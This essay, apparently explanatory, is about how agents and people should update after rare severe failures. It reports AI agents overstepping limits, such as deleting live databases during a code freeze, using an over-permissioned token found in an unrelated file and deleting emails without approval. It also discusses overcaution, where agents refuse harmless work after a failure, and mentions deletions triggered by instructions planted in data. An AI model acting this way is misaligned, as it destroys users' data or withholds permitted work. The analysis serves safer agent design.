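# Learning from rare severe mistakes without becoming too cautious

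## The two ways to mislearn from a severe mistake

A person, animal, organisation or computer program can mislearn from a severe mistake in two ways. It can learn too little and repeat the mistake, or learn too much and give up useful actions because they resemble it. The problem arises when an agent must change its behaviour after a failure that did far more harm than its successes usually do good, and that it has seen only once or a few times. Decision theorists, psychologists, computer scientists and organisational researchers have each studied versions of this problem. In *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer*, March, Sproull and Tamuz (1991) examined how organisations use infrequent events to interpret their own history. Many new cases have recently come from AI agents, meaning language models that can run commands, edit files and operate other software for a user.

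### One deletion, three lessons

Suppose a hosting company lets an AI agent manage its servers. The disks are nearly full, so an engineer tells the agent to delete old files. The agent finds a folder called shop_2023, assumes from the name that it's no longer needed, and deletes it. The folder held the database of a customer's online shop, which was still taking orders.

The company now has to correct the agent. It could tell the agent never to delete shop_2023, but next month the agent would delete clinic_2022, another customer's live database. It could ban the agent from deleting anything. No customer would lose data that way again, but the disks would fill up and the engineer would have to clear them by hand. Or it could teach the agent to check, before deleting data, whether they are live, meaning that a running program still reads or writes them. The agent would look for open connections,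 check the time of the last write, and ask the engineer if it still couldn't tell.

| What the agent meets next | Spares only shop_2023 | Deletes nothing | Checks whether data are live |
|---|---|---|---|
| shop_2023 again, after the company has restored it | keeps it | keeps it | keeps it |
| clinic_2022, in daily use | deletes it (wrong) | keeps it | keeps it |
| logs_2023, which no program uses | deletes it | keeps it (wrong) | deletes it |
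| a test database that the engineers have finished with | deletes it | keeps it (wrong) | deletes it |

The example is invented, but real agents have made similar mistakes. In July 2025, an agent on the coding platform Replit deleted a live company database during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change the running system. It wiped out data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025). Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* describes how, in April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production (live) database of PocketOS, a small software company, along with its backups, in one call to the cloud provider. According to Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, the agent was working on a task in staging, a copy of the system used for testing, when it hit a credential that did not match. It then found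 a token with excessive permissions in an unrelated file.

A *severe mistake* is a failure that does far more harm than a usual success does good, and that the agent has seen only once or a few times. If clearing a folder saves the hosting company ten dollars and losing a customer's database costs it a hundred thousand, one accident cancels the gain from ten thousand clearings. Agents can cause such harm more easily than chatbots can. According to *Designing for Doubt* (2026), a user who reads a chatbot's wrong answer can discard it, while an agent's wrong action changes something outside the conversation and may be impossible to reverse. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 207 incidents and exploits involving agents and files. Among the cases where the reports showed whether the data could be recovered, 40% were unrecoverable, 23% with total loss and 17% with partial loss.

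A mistake can be severe even if it can be repaired. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) reserves "catastrophe" for irreparable errors, and by that standard the Replit and PocketOS deletions were not catastrophes. Replit's own rollback restored the first database, and the cloud provider recovered the second from its own backups. But in both cases the agent had no access to the safeguard and had done nothing to keep it in place. That is a reason to judge such a mistake by what it put at risk as well as by what the company lost in the end.

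The *scope* of a lesson is the set of situations to which the agent applies it. A *proportionate update* is a change in behaviour whose strength and scope match what the failure shows about the risk and its cause. In the example, the failure happened because the agent inferred from a name that something was unused, and the check for live data addresses that cause. *Under-reaction* means the mistake, or a close variant, remains likely after the update, as it does for the agent with the one-line list. *Over-reaction* means the update makes the agent avoid or refuse cases where acting was right.

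OpenAI seems to have made a correction that fit the mistake in 2026. Willison (2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux, who leads work on the company's coding agent Codex, on a handful of reports that the model GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files. Most often, the model had tried to reuse the setting that points to the user's home directory for a temporary folder, and had then deleted the home directory by mistake. Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026), a second-hand account, reports that Codex now verifies the target of any deletion command before running it. If so, Codex can still delete files, but with a check at the step that went wrong.

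A single update can also combine both errors. Suppose the hosting company forbids its agent to run any delete command. The agent can no longer clear dead log files, but it can still destroy a live database by other means. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian trade-press article based on a developer's Reddit post, describes one such loss. Claude Opus 5 ran a comparison command in Prisma, a tool for managing the structure of databases, and named the live database as the "shadow" copy. Prisma empties the shadow copy before rebuilding it, so all 22 tables were gone within minutes. Overwriting does similar harm, and in the file incidents above, agents' harmful writes (44%) were more common than deletions (39%).

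Kaya and colleagues found the same gap in database permissions. They tested a restricted set-up in which an agent could still delete rows but, on most database systems, could not drop whole tables. On four of the systems, the loss of original rows stayed almost as high as before, and between a third and a little over half of it came from deletions that followed an instruction planted in the data. A lesson about the form of an accident can fail in the same way, although a permission is not itself a learned lesson.

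### How strongly, how widely, for how long

The company has three separate decisions to make about its correction. One is how strongly the agent should update, meaning how much more likely it should now think a disaster is and how much delay and human attention it should spend to prevent one. The agent could quickly check the time of the last write, or it could wait for an engineer to approve every deletion. Waiting for approval is safer for the data, but it slows the work and takes up the engineer's time. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that Claude Code by default asks for approval of every file write and every command, so users cannot start a large task and walk away. Some developers bypass the checks altogether, so a precaution that is too strict for daily work may end up providing no protection.

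The scope of a lesson can vary independently of its strength. The lesson might cover customer databases, all stored data, or every action that is hard to undo, including payments and emails. A quick look before any irreversible step is a mild lesson with a wide scope, while a flat ban on touching customer databases is a harsh one with a narrow scope. The people who train a model do not fully control the scope. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless example. The company had rewarded a playful style only when a "Nerdy" personality option was on, and the reward happened to favour metaphors about goblins and gremlins. During training, mentions of these creatures rose with the option on, and by nearly the same proportion with it off.

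The remaining decision is how to keep the lesson, since an agent can have the right rule and still lose it. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) recounts how the agent OpenClaw deleted emails belonging to a safety director at Meta, who had told it to wait for her approval. By her account, the agent lost that instruction when it summarised its own conversation history. The opposite problem is keeping a mistaken lesson after there is no longer any reason for it.

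### Some terms from machine learning

A *policy* is the rule, explicit or not, by which an agent picks an action in each situation. In a language model, the policy is encoded in the weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. A *reward* is a number that scores what the agent did. In *reinforcement learning*, the agent acts and receives a reward, and training then changes the policy to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely.

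OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), a safety report on a coding model, describes reinforcement learning to prevent data loss. OpenAI had found that its coding models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they encountered a user's edits. It therefore trained the new model with a simulated user who kept making conflicting edits, and rewarded the model for not reverting them. The report also warns that a simple request such as "clean the folder" can mask a dangerous command. Whether a model trained to preserve a user's edits will also handle that request carefully depends on how broadly it applies what it learned.

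*Fine-tuning* is further training of a trained model, usually on a much smaller set of examples, to adjust how it behaves. Developers may do this with rewards or by having the model imitate sample answers. A *refusal* is a response that declines a request. Instead of refusing or complying right away, a model can ask a question. *AgentAbstain (2026)*, a set of tests of whether agents refrain from acting when they should, includes a task whose instructions escalated from archiving one file to permanently deleting everything in a documents folder. Google's Gemini 3 Flash immediately deleted everything, including the archive it had just made. A prudent agent would have asked for confirmation first.

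An agent that checks for danger can make two kinds of error. A *false positive* is an alarm over a harmless case, as when the agent mistakes unused log files for live data and keeps them. A *false negative* is a danger that the agent misses. Anthropic's auto mode, a compromise between requiring a person to approve every action and requiring no approval, uses a classifier to sort proposed actions into risky and acceptable ones. The Decoder notes that the classifier can let risky actions through when the context is ambiguous, and can also block harmless ones. An agent that reacts too little to a severe mistake still has too many false negatives, and one that reacts too much adds false positives.

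### More caution and better judgement

After the accident, the hosting company wants fewer false negatives, and it can get them in two ways. Suppose the agent judges folders only by their names. The older the year in the name, the more confident it is that nobody needs the data, and above a certain level of confidence it deletes the folder. The company can raise that level so that the agent deletes only folders whose names go back at least ten years. The agent will then destroy fewer live databases, but it will also leave many dead files on the disks, because it still knows only each folder's name. It can't tell a live shop_2023 from a dead logs_2023, so wherever the company sets the level, the agent will keep both or delete both. This is a *threshold shift*, in which the agent becomes more cautious everywhere without getting better at telling dangerous cases from safe ones.

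The other route is to give the agent better evidence. Once it checks open connections and recent writes, it can tell shop_2023 from logs_2023, keeping the first and deleting the second. This improves its *discrimination*, the ability to tell dangerous cases from safe ones, whatever its general level of caution. A count of lost databases cannot show which of the two changes occurred, because both reduce it.

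OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has an example of each. OpenAI trained the model so that its refusal boundary can become more conservative for users the company has flagged as potentially high-risk. This is a threshold shift, and the model presumably now refuses some harmless requests from those users. For requests in general, OpenAI reports that Astra handles harmful ones more safely than its predecessors did and is less likely to refuse harmless ones, a combination that a threshold shift alone could not have produced.

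*LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed to improve discrimination directly. It corrects a guardrail, a program that allows or blocks an agent's actions, using occasional user reports of the guardrail's mistakes. The system turns these reports into broad rules and adds narrower local rules where similar cases call for opposite decisions. In one example, whether to share that a friend attended a lecture depends on whether the event was an ordinary public talk or a fringe gathering. When the researchers tested the system's parts separately, the local rules brought the largest improvement.

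A threshold shift can still be sensible as a temporary measure. The day after the accident, the hosting company may not know the cause, so an order to ask before every deletion is reasonable. The order becomes an over-reaction if the company keeps it after finding the cause.

### What a single accident leaves open

The agent deleted a paying customer's folder, which had a year in its name and held a database. The disks were nearly full, the engineer had used the word "old", and the agent had not looked for open connections. Many rules based on these facts would have prevented the accident, including "never delete a database", "never trust a year in a name", "never clear files when the disks are full" and "check whether the data are in use". They differ only in how they apply to other cases, so the accident alone gives no reason to choose one over another.

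More routine data may not help. Folders with old names are almost always unused, so an agent trained on thousands of routine cleanups can do very well by going by names alone. To learn to judge folders by use rather than by name, it would need examples of folders with old names that are still in use and folders with new names that are not, which routine work seldom contains. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* makes the general point that training a model on an objective does not guarantee that the model learns to pursue it, rather than a proxy that happened to correlate with it.

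The failures are also few. In the system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI reported that the model went beyond users' intent more often than its predecessor, but absolute rates remained low, which is good for users but leaves little to learn from. Kim and colleagues point out that a rule supported by one case and contradicted by none has a perfect record but hardly any evidence behind it. Their system therefore scores a broad rule by a cautious lower estimate of its reliability. If the estimate starts by treating every level of reliability as equally likely, and takes the value that the true reliability has a 95% chance of exceeding, one supporting case gives a score of about 0.22, and twenty give about 0.87.

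People also find this hard. *Cognitive Reactions to Rare Events* lists wishful thinking, reliance on prior beliefs, biased probabilities and cautious action among the responses to the uncertainty that rare events cause. Wishful thinking would make under-reaction more likely, and cautious action can become over-reaction.

The agent also can't find out which rule is best by trying again. According to *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, nearly all of learning theory assumes that a learner can recover from any error, but the hosting company will not harm more customers for the sake of an experiment. Someone has to build the missing cases on purpose. Kaya and colleagues did this by inventing a shop with production and staging copies, where small language models worked through tasks such as cleaning up staging or freeing disk space.

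The losses had different causes. On the database system Valkey, in 23 of the 57 trials with losses, a command meant for staging emptied production, because every connection started in production. The lesson there is to confirm which database one is connected to. Across all the systems in their default state, more than half of the trials with losses (215 of 392) destroyed only a backup copy of the orders. The check for live data would not have saved the backup, since no running program uses it.

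## How strongly one failure should change belief and action

After a severe mistake, an agent may have to revise two estimates: how likely the action is to fail, and how much harm a failure does. People easily confuse the two, because a failure that did terrible harm can also seem likely to happen again. Each estimate needs its own evidence. For example, the hosting company learns from a repair bill what a failure costs, but not how often to expect one.

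Suppose the company's agent also installs security updates on customers' servers. Each successful update saves $10 of an engineer's time, while a failed one takes the server down and costs the company $4,000 in repairs and refunds. An update has just failed for the first time, and the company wants to know whether the agent should keep installing them.

### The threshold rule

Let B be the gain from a success, L the loss from a failure and p the probability of failure. If the agent installs an update, it gains B with probability 1 − p and loses L with probability p, so on average it gains (1 − p)B − pL. If it leaves the job to an engineer, it gains and loses nothing. Installing is therefore better when (1 − p)B is greater than pL, which is the same as

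p < B / (B + L).

Here L is 400 times B, so the threshold is 1/401, or about 0.0025. The agent should continue updating if one update in 1,000 fails but stop if one in 100 fails, even though 99% of updates would still succeed.

An agent can have good reason to stop even if it thinks failure is no more likely than before. If the company had guessed that a failed update costs $1,000, it would have set the threshold at about 0.01. Finding that the true cost is $4,000 would lower the threshold below 0.005, so an agent that puts the risk at 0.005 should now stop, although its estimate hasn't changed. Even a modest imbalance in costs lowers the threshold considerably, from 0.5 when L equals B to 0.1 when L is nine times B. McKay and Efferson (2010), in *The Subtleties of Error Management*, prove that the threshold changes fastest where the imbalance is small.

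Doctors have a version of this rule for patients whose diagnosis is uncertain. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) traces it to a model by Pauker and Kassirer. A doctor should treat once the probability of disease exceeds the harm of treating a healthy patient divided by the sum of that harm and the benefit of treating a sick one. The paper also warns against double counting. If doctors define a disease by the outcome that the treatment should prevent, such as a new blood clot, then that outcome enters both the probability and the loss. An agent makes a similar mistake if it raises both p and L because one accident was horrific.

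The rule assumes that only the average result matters, whereas some objectives in reinforcement learning give the worst outcomes extra weight.

### One failure, two conclusions

Two agents expect a failure rate of 0.001, safely below the threshold. Each then installs 100 updates, one of which fails. The observed rate of 0.01 is four times the threshold, but neither agent should simply adopt that rate as its new estimate, because both had some evidence before they started.

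A common way to represent such evidence is a *Beta distribution*, a curve that shows how plausible each possible failure rate is. Its shape depends on two numbers, a and b, which can be read as counts of earlier failures and successes, though they don't have to be whole numbers. The expected failure rate is a/(a + b). After new runs, the agent adds the number of failures to a and the number of successes to b.

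Suppose both agents have read another company's records, which list one failure in 1,000 updates. The trusting agent thinks the other company's servers are just like those of its own customers, so it counts every entry in full. The sceptical agent suspects that they differ, so it counts every entry at a tenth of its weight.

| | Trusting agent | Sceptical agent |
|---|---|---|
| Belief at the start | Beta(1, 999) | Beta(0.1, 99.9) |
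| Expected failure rate at the start | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Belief after 1 failure and 99 successes | Beta(2, 1098) | Beta(1.1, 198.9) |
| Expected failure rate afterwards | 2/1,100, about 0.0018 | 1.1/200, or 0.0055 |
| Average result of the next update | gains about $2.70 | loses about $12 |
| Decision at a threshold of 0.0025 | goes on | stops |

Both agents did the arithmetic correctly, but they disagree about whether the other company's record applies to their servers. An engineer could investigate that by comparing the machines. Two failures in the 100 runs would have raised the trusting agent's estimate to 0.0027, and it would have stopped too.

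The sceptical agent's belief changes so much because it was initially spread over a wide range of failure rates. Beta(0.1, 99.9) gives a two-thirds chance that the servers' true failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, but also about a 2% chance that it is above 1 in 100. One failure makes the higher rates much more probable. The trusting agent initially gave a rate above 1 in 100 a probability of less than 1 in 20,000.

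### An isolated accident or a lasting fault

Both agents assume that the failure rate stays the same from run to run, which is a poor assumption when something has just changed. Under this assumption, the order of events makes no difference, so a failure on the first update counts as much as one on the hundredth.

Suppose the agent has installed 99 updates without trouble, and the company then gives it a new installation tool. Isolated accidents spoil one update in 2,000, whatever the tool. There is also a 1 in 200 chance that the new tool has a lasting fault, which would spoil one update in ten. The risk on the next update is then

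0.995 × 0.0005 + 0.005 × 0.1, or about 0.001,

which is where the other two agents began. Isolated accidents contribute half of this risk and the possible fault contributes the other half. So if the first update with the new tool fails, the chance that the tool is faulty jumps from 1 in 200 to about 1 in 2. The risk on the following update becomes roughly 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.05. This is fifty times what it was and twenty times the threshold, and going ahead would lose about $190 on average. After a single failure, the agent should stop at once.

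If the agent had been using the new tool for all 100 updates, the same failure would barely change its risk estimate. A tool that spoils one update in ten would complete 99 updates without spoiling any only about three times in 100,000. The agent could therefore treat the failure as an isolated accident and leave its estimate at about 0.0005. One failure in 100 runs supports a risk estimate of 0.05 in one case and 0.0005 in the other, depending on when the fault could have appeared.

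A strong response to a failure can be brief. If an engineer can inspect the tool for $100, the inspection costs less than the expected loss from one more update. If it rules out a fault, the risk returns to 0.0005 and the agent can resume work at full speed. In the tests by Kaya and colleagues, Valkey connections always opened in production, which was a lasting fault that an inspection could have found.

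The conclusion depends little on how strongly the agent suspected the tool beforehand. Even if it had put the chance of a fault at only 1 in 9,000, one failure on the first update would have pushed the risk just above the threshold. The conclusion depends more on how often a faulty tool would fail, so the agent needs some reason to think the rate would be one in ten.

### Why many false alarms can be right

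An agent that follows the threshold rule will often stop when nothing was going to go wrong. Randolph Nesse, who studies how evolution shaped the body's defences, calls this the *smoke detector principle*. When a missed danger does far more harm than a false alarm, the best possible detector goes off falsely much of the time.

*Natural selection and the regulation of defenses* (Nesse, 2005) gives the example of an impala that hears a noise behind a bush, too loud for a mouse but not clearly a lion. Running away uses 300 kilocalories, and an attack means an average loss of 300,000. If running gives complete protection, the impala should run whenever the chance of a lion is above 1 in 1,000. This is the threshold rule again, with B as the energy used by running and B + L as the full loss from an attack. For noises at that threshold, 999 out of 1,000 flights will be false alarms. At its own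 threshold, the update agent would reject 400 safe updates for every one that would have failed.

Louder noises are more likely to come from lions, so an animal does better than that across all its flights. Nesse also works out a case where one cue in ten comes from real danger, an attack does a thousand times as much harm as fleeing, and the signals from dangerous and harmless sources overlap. Under the best policy, the animal flees from 91% of harmless cues, and 89% of all its flights are false alarms. If its senses improve until the average signals from the two sources are twice as far apart, false alarms fall to 65% of flights. Nesse considers this only a small improvement, but by the same formula the animal flees from only about 21% of harmless cues and still misses fewer than one danger in 1,000. Better discrimination can therefore spare an animal most of its pointless running even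 when most of the remaining flights are false alarms. Nesse (2018) notes in *The smoke detector principle* that better information can reduce false alarms without making the animal less safe.

These figures describe what would be best, not what real animals do. Nesse found no measurements of how far dangerous and harmless signals overlap in nature.

A critic can't show that an agent is too cautious just by counting its false alarms or watching how its behaviour changes. McKay and Efferson show that an agent will avoid a harmful error more often if it comes to think the danger is more likely or the error is more harmful, and also if it becomes surer that one kind of error is worse than the other. Nobody can tell from its choices alone which of these beliefs changed. The critic has to ask what probability the agent assigned and compare it with how often such cases go wrong. If an agent puts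 the chance that an update will fail at one in a hundred when only one in 10,000 does, it has over-reacted in its beliefs. If its probabilities are accurate, the dispute is about how bad each kind of error is.

### How much caution the principle can excuse

One weakness of the principle is that people can use it to defend almost any refusal by imagining a bad enough disaster. Nesse calls the principle a biological version of Pascal's Wager, the argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward is worth any finite sacrifice. The threshold rule has the same weakness, because the threshold falls towards zero as L grows without limit.

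But the company can also use the rule to calculate how large a loss would justify each refusal. An agent that refuses an update when the risk of failure is 0.001 gives up an average gain of about $6. Refusing is right only if a failure costs more than 999 times the $10 gain from a successful update, or $9,990. At a risk of 0.0001, a failure would have to cost nearly $100,000. The company knows that a failed update costs $4,000, so it can reject both refusals.

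Nesse applies a similar test to the ban many towns have on parking beside fire hydrants. The chance that a fire engine will use a particular hydrant on a given day is below 1 in 100,000. If a day's parking is worth ten dollars, the ban pays for itself only if a clear space saves more than a million dollars each time an engine uses the hydrant. Nesse suspects that towns would be safer if they charged for these spaces and gave the money to the fire department.

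Refusing also has risks. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, makes this point against strong forms of the precautionary principle, which require governments to regulate an activity even if nobody can show that it is likely to do significant harm. He argues that such a principle is paralysing because it forbids both regulation and inaction. The update agent faces the same difficulty, since a server without its security updates is open to attack. If an attack on such a server would cost $4,000 and is as likely as a failed update, refusing the update is no safer than installing it.

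The rule also treats each decision as if it were the only one. Trimmer, Ehlman and colleagues (2017), in *The erroneous signals of detection theory*, modelled an animal that uses one unit of energy in each time step and finds two if it forages. It dies if it runs out of energy or forages while a predator is near, and it can breed once it has stored ten units. When they raised the chance of a predator from 5% to 20% per step, the best policy was to flee only at a stronger warning than before. The animal has to eat eventually, so if the danger is permanent, fleeing only postpones the risk and leaves it hungrier the next time it forages. Waiting makes sense if the danger may soon pass.

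The update agent should wait if engineers can repair a faulty tool by tomorrow. If the risk is permanent and the company must install the updates eventually, waiting does not reduce it.

Caution can also lead to more caution. According to Nesse, people who have had a panic attack react as if they had met a real danger, and become more susceptible to further attacks. An agent could get into the same loop if it recorded its own alarms as failures. Starting from Beta(1, 999), two such entries would raise its estimate to 3/1,002, or about 0.003. It would then stop installing updates even though no server had gone down.

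### Good decisions with bad results

When the trusting agent installed the update that failed, it estimated the risk at 0.001. At that risk, installing an update gains about $6 on average, so the agent made a good decision and had bad luck. A manager who has just paid the $4,000 may find this hard to accept because of *outcome bias*, the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out, even when the outcome gives no new information about the decision's quality.

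Baron and Hershey (1988), *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, tested whether people judge a decision by its outcome even when they are told everything the decision maker knew. In the first experiment, 20 students read about medical choices and rated them from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). One choice concerned a bypass operation that would relieve a man's chest pain and lengthen his life, but that kills 8% of patients. The students rated the physician's decision 0.85 on average when the man survived and −0.05 when he died. Across all such pairs of cases, they rated the successful version higher 44% of the time and the unsuccessful one higher 9% of the time. Seven of the last eight students said, when asked, that outcomes ought not to count, but the ratings of those seven still showed the bias.

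Twenty students is a small sample, but Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) found the effect again in a preregistered replication with 692 people recruited online (*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*).

Outcomes sometimes carry information. Baron and Hershey compare two decks of cards. Each card drawn from a deck with an unknown mix of red and black reveals a little about the mix, but cards drawn from an ordinary deck and put back reveal nothing, because the proportions are already known. In the Beta example, the ordinary deck corresponds to a count so large that one more card would not change the estimate.

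Baron and Hershey also used these decks in an experiment with a class of 111 students. Each student imagined that a classmate was choosing decks for both of them, and that a red card would win each of them $20. In one version, the classmate started with the unknown deck, then switched to the ordinary one. After two wins, 13 students became more willing to let the classmate choose again and one became less willing. After two losses, three became more willing and 12 became less willing. Yet switching made more sense after a loss, because a black card was some evidence that the unknown deck held few red ones.

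A company that judges decisions by how they turned out can push its agent towards either error. If it punishes sound decisions that ended badly, the agent learns to avoid useful work. If it rewards reckless decisions that happened to end well, such as months of deleting folders by name, it makes a severe mistake more likely. Chance failures can mislead language-model agents in the same way when they write lessons for themselves. When a decision turns out badly, Baron and Hershey suggest reviewing it using only what the person who made it knew at the time.

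### Doctors after a patient bled

*Impact of adverse events on prescribing warfarin in patients with atrial fibrillation* (Choudhry, Anderson and colleagues, BMJ, 2006) measured how much one bad outcome changed what experienced Canadian doctors did. Warfarin slows blood clotting. It lowers the risk of stroke in people with atrial fibrillation, a common heart rhythm disorder, but it can also cause severe bleeding. The researchers searched Ontario health records for patients admitted to hospital with such a bleed while taking warfarin. They found 530 doctors who had cared for one of these patients and had also treated other people with atrial fibrillation in both the 90 days before the bleed and the 90 days after.

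For each doctor, the researchers paired the last of these other patients before the bleed with the first one after it. Because this compared each doctor's own decisions, lasting differences between doctors in training or willingness to take risks could not explain the result. The share of patients who received warfarin fell from 48.5% before the bleed to 41.9% after it. The researchers repeated the comparison with patients from later periods. They did the same for doctors whose patient with atrial fibrillation had a stroke while *not* taking warfarin (704 doctors in the first period).

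| Days after the event | Odds of prescribing warfarin after a bleed, relative to before | The same after a stroke without warfarin |
|---|---|---|
| 0–90 | 0.79 (0.62 to 1.00) | 0.95 (0.75 to 1.19) |
| 91–180 | 0.60 (0.46 to 0.79) | 1.05 (0.82 to 1.34) |
| 181–270 | 0.61 (0.46 to 0.81) | 1.22 (0.96 to 1.55) |
| 271–360 | 0.72 (0.54 to 0.97) | 1.23 (0.96 to 1.58) |

A figure below 1 means that doctors prescribed warfarin less than before, and the brackets give the 95% confidence interval. The estimates adjust for patients' risks of stroke and bleeding. In the second period, about 12 of every 100 patients who would otherwise have received warfarin did not. As a check, the researchers also looked at prescriptions of ACE inhibitors, a type of heart drug, and found no significant change after either event. The drop in warfarin is therefore less likely to reflect a general change in the doctors'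 prescribing or in how sick their patients were.

The researchers found no significant change in warfarin use after a stroke. But with 704 pairs, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a 30% rise in the odds and could easily have missed a smaller one, and the later estimates do lean towards more prescribing. Still, doctors clearly did not respond to strokes as they did to bleeds. Choudhry and colleagues suggest that a dramatic bleed is easy to remember, and that doctors may regret harm caused by giving a drug more than harm caused by withholding one.

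Whether the doctors over-reacted depends on what they could learn from one bleed. A doctor who knows the research on warfarin should learn very little. If that knowledge is equivalent to having seen 30 bleeds in 1,000 patients, one more bleed raises the estimated risk from 3.0% to 3.1%, which hardly justifies withholding the drug from 12 patients in 100. Going without warfarin was dangerous too, because more than 90% of the patients, before and after the bleed, were at high risk of stroke. But a bleed could also have been a sign of a lasting fault in the doctor's own practice, such as careless monitoring of doses. The records don't show how often this was so. A doctor who found such a fault would have had good reason to monitor doses much more closely while still prescribing warfarin to the patients who needed it.

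## How far a lesson should spread to similar situations

After an update crashes one server, the hosting company needs to know which other servers are at risk. Suppose the crashed server runs version 20 of a database program, and other customers run versions 21 to 26. Nobody has found the cause yet, so the fault may be in version 20 alone, or several versions may share it.

The agent might become very wary of version 20, less wary of version 21 and hardly wary at all of version 26. A *generalization gradient* is the rate at which a learned response weakens as situations become less like the original one. The steeper the gradient, the less the lesson spreads to other situations.

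### Why similar cases deserve some suspicion

In 1987, the psychologist Roger Shepard proposed that people and animals generalize according to one simple curve. Once a learner has found that one thing has a certain consequence, its tendency to expect the same from another thing falls exponentially with the difference between them:

g(d) = e^(−kd)

Here d is how different the two things seem to the learner, and k sets how steep the gradient is. Each extra step of difference reduces the response by the same proportion, for example by half.

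Shepard also argued that this is a sensible way to reason. Things with the same consequence often form a class, such as the poisonous berries in a wood, and a learner who has met one member doesn't know how far the class extends. Similarly, the agent doesn't know how many versions share the database fault. Suppose the fault affects an unbroken run of one, two, three or four versions that includes version 20, and that each length is equally likely. A run of two is either 19 and 20 or 20 and 21, so it has a one in two chance of including version 21. The chance is two in three for a run of three and three in four for a run of four. Averaged over all four lengths, version 21 has a 48% chance of sharing the fault, version 22 a 21% chance and version 23 a 6% chance. The agent should therefore suspect nearby versions even though it can tell them apart from version 20.

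Shepard's exact curve follows if the fault can have any width s and the learner's belief about s has the density k²se^(−ks). A fault of width s that covers the original case also covers a case at distance d with probability (s − d)/s, or zero if s is smaller than d. Averaging over all widths gives

∫ k²se^(−ks) × (s − d)/s ds = e^(−kd), with s running from d to infinity.

The average width under this belief is 2/k, so the broader a learner expects dangers to be, the gentler its gradient should be.

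### A narrow gradient and a wide one

Suppose two agents know about the crash. For each version further from the crash, the first agent divides the chance of a shared fault by ten, and the second divides it by two. A failed update still costs $4,000 and a successful one saves $10, so the risk threshold remains about 0.0025. As with the faulty tool, the fault spoils one update in ten, so an agent should stop at any version where the chance of a shared fault is above 0.025. In fact, versions 20 to 22 have the fault.

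| Version | Has the fault | Narrow gradient: chance and decision | Wide gradient: chance and decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | yes | 1, stops | 1, stops |
| 21 | yes | 0.1, stops | 0.5, stops |
| 22 | yes | 0.01, updates (wrong) | 0.25, stops |
| 23 | no | 0.001, updates | 0.13, stops (wrong) |
| 24 | no | 0.0001, updates | 0.06, stops (wrong) |
| 25 | no | 0.00001, updates | 0.03, stops (wrong) |
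| 26 | no | 0.000001, updates | 0.016, updates |

If ten servers run each version, the narrow agent can expect one crash among its ten updates to version 22 servers, for a net loss of about $3,900. The wide agent gives up 30 harmless updates worth $300 in total. The wide agent loses more if only one server runs version 22 and a hundred run each of the next three versions.

The formula above gives the wide agent an expected fault span of about three versions, which is correct. The agent still stops on three harmless versions because a crash is so much worse than a missed update. Dunsmoor and Paz (2015) give the same reason for the spread of fear in animals and people.

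An agent's caution can therefore spread further without any change in its belief about how far the fault extends. If a crash cost $40,000, the agents would refuse any version with more than about a 0.0025 chance of sharing the fault. The narrow agent would then also refuse version 22, and the wide agent would refuse everything up to version 28, if such versions existed. With an exponential gradient, however, a tenfold increase in the loss makes the narrow agent refuse only one more version and the wide agent about three more.

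### Measuring how far fear spreads

Psychologists measure these gradients by teaching people to fear one thing and then showing them others that resemble it. Lissek, Rabin and colleagues (2010) did this with 19 patients with panic disorder and 19 people with no psychiatric diagnosis. They showed participants ten rings on a screen, with diameters rising in equal steps from 2 to 4.7 inches. The largest ring was the danger cue and the smallest was the safe cue for half the participants, and these were reversed for the other half.

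In the training phase, participants saw the danger ring 12 times, nine of them with an electric shock to the wrist, and the safe ring 12 times without one. In the test phase, the researchers added the eight rings of intermediate size, which never came with a shock. They still gave shocks on half the showings of the danger ring so that the fear would not fade. People blink harder at a sudden noise when they are afraid, so the researchers measured fear by playing a burst of noise through headphones while a ring was on the screen and recording how strongly the muscle under the left eye contracted.

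The table shows how much harder participants blinked at each ring than at the safe one, as an effect size (d) in standard deviations. The researchers grouped the intermediate rings in pairs.

| Ring on the screen | Patients with panic disorder | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Danger ring | 1.14 | 1.27 |
| Nearest pair | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Second pair | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| Third pair | 0.56 | 0.14 |
| Pair nearest the safe ring | 0.37 | 0.20 |

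Both groups feared the danger ring and its nearest neighbours about equally. Beyond those rings, the comparison group's fear dropped so sharply that the researchers could no longer reliably detect it, but the patients' fear remained detectable up to the third pair. The patients had also learned the difference between the danger ring and the safe ring less well. In training, they rated the safe ring as riskier and the danger ring as less risky than the comparison group did.

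This study had only 19 people in each group, too few to be conclusive. *A meta-analysis of conditioned fear generalization in anxiety-related disorders* (2022) combined 16 studies, with 439 anxious participants and 428 others, and confirmed that fear spreads further in the anxious groups. A later study protocol, *Dynamics of Fear‐Generalization Processes and Their Predictive Value*, describes the difference found in such meta-analyses as modest but consistent.

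The gradient is much less informative about individuals than about groups. In *Psychometric Considerations in Assessing Fear Generalization as a Predictor of Anxiety*, Stegmann, Reutter and colleagues (2025) calculated several common measures of how far each person's fear spread in two samples of healthy people (1,175 and 256). None of the measures was related to anxious traits. The two halves of the test agreed only moderately for people's own ratings and poorly for sweating. In *Predicting Emotional Distress, Based on Acquisition, Extinction, Avoidance, and Generalization Learning*, Carpentier, Hermans and Scheveneels (2024) recruited 655 students and followed them for up to six months. The spread of fear at the start mostly failed to predict later distress, but the test showed each circle only twice. Measures this noisy can reveal a difference between patients and healthy people as groups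 and still be useless for ranking healthy individuals.

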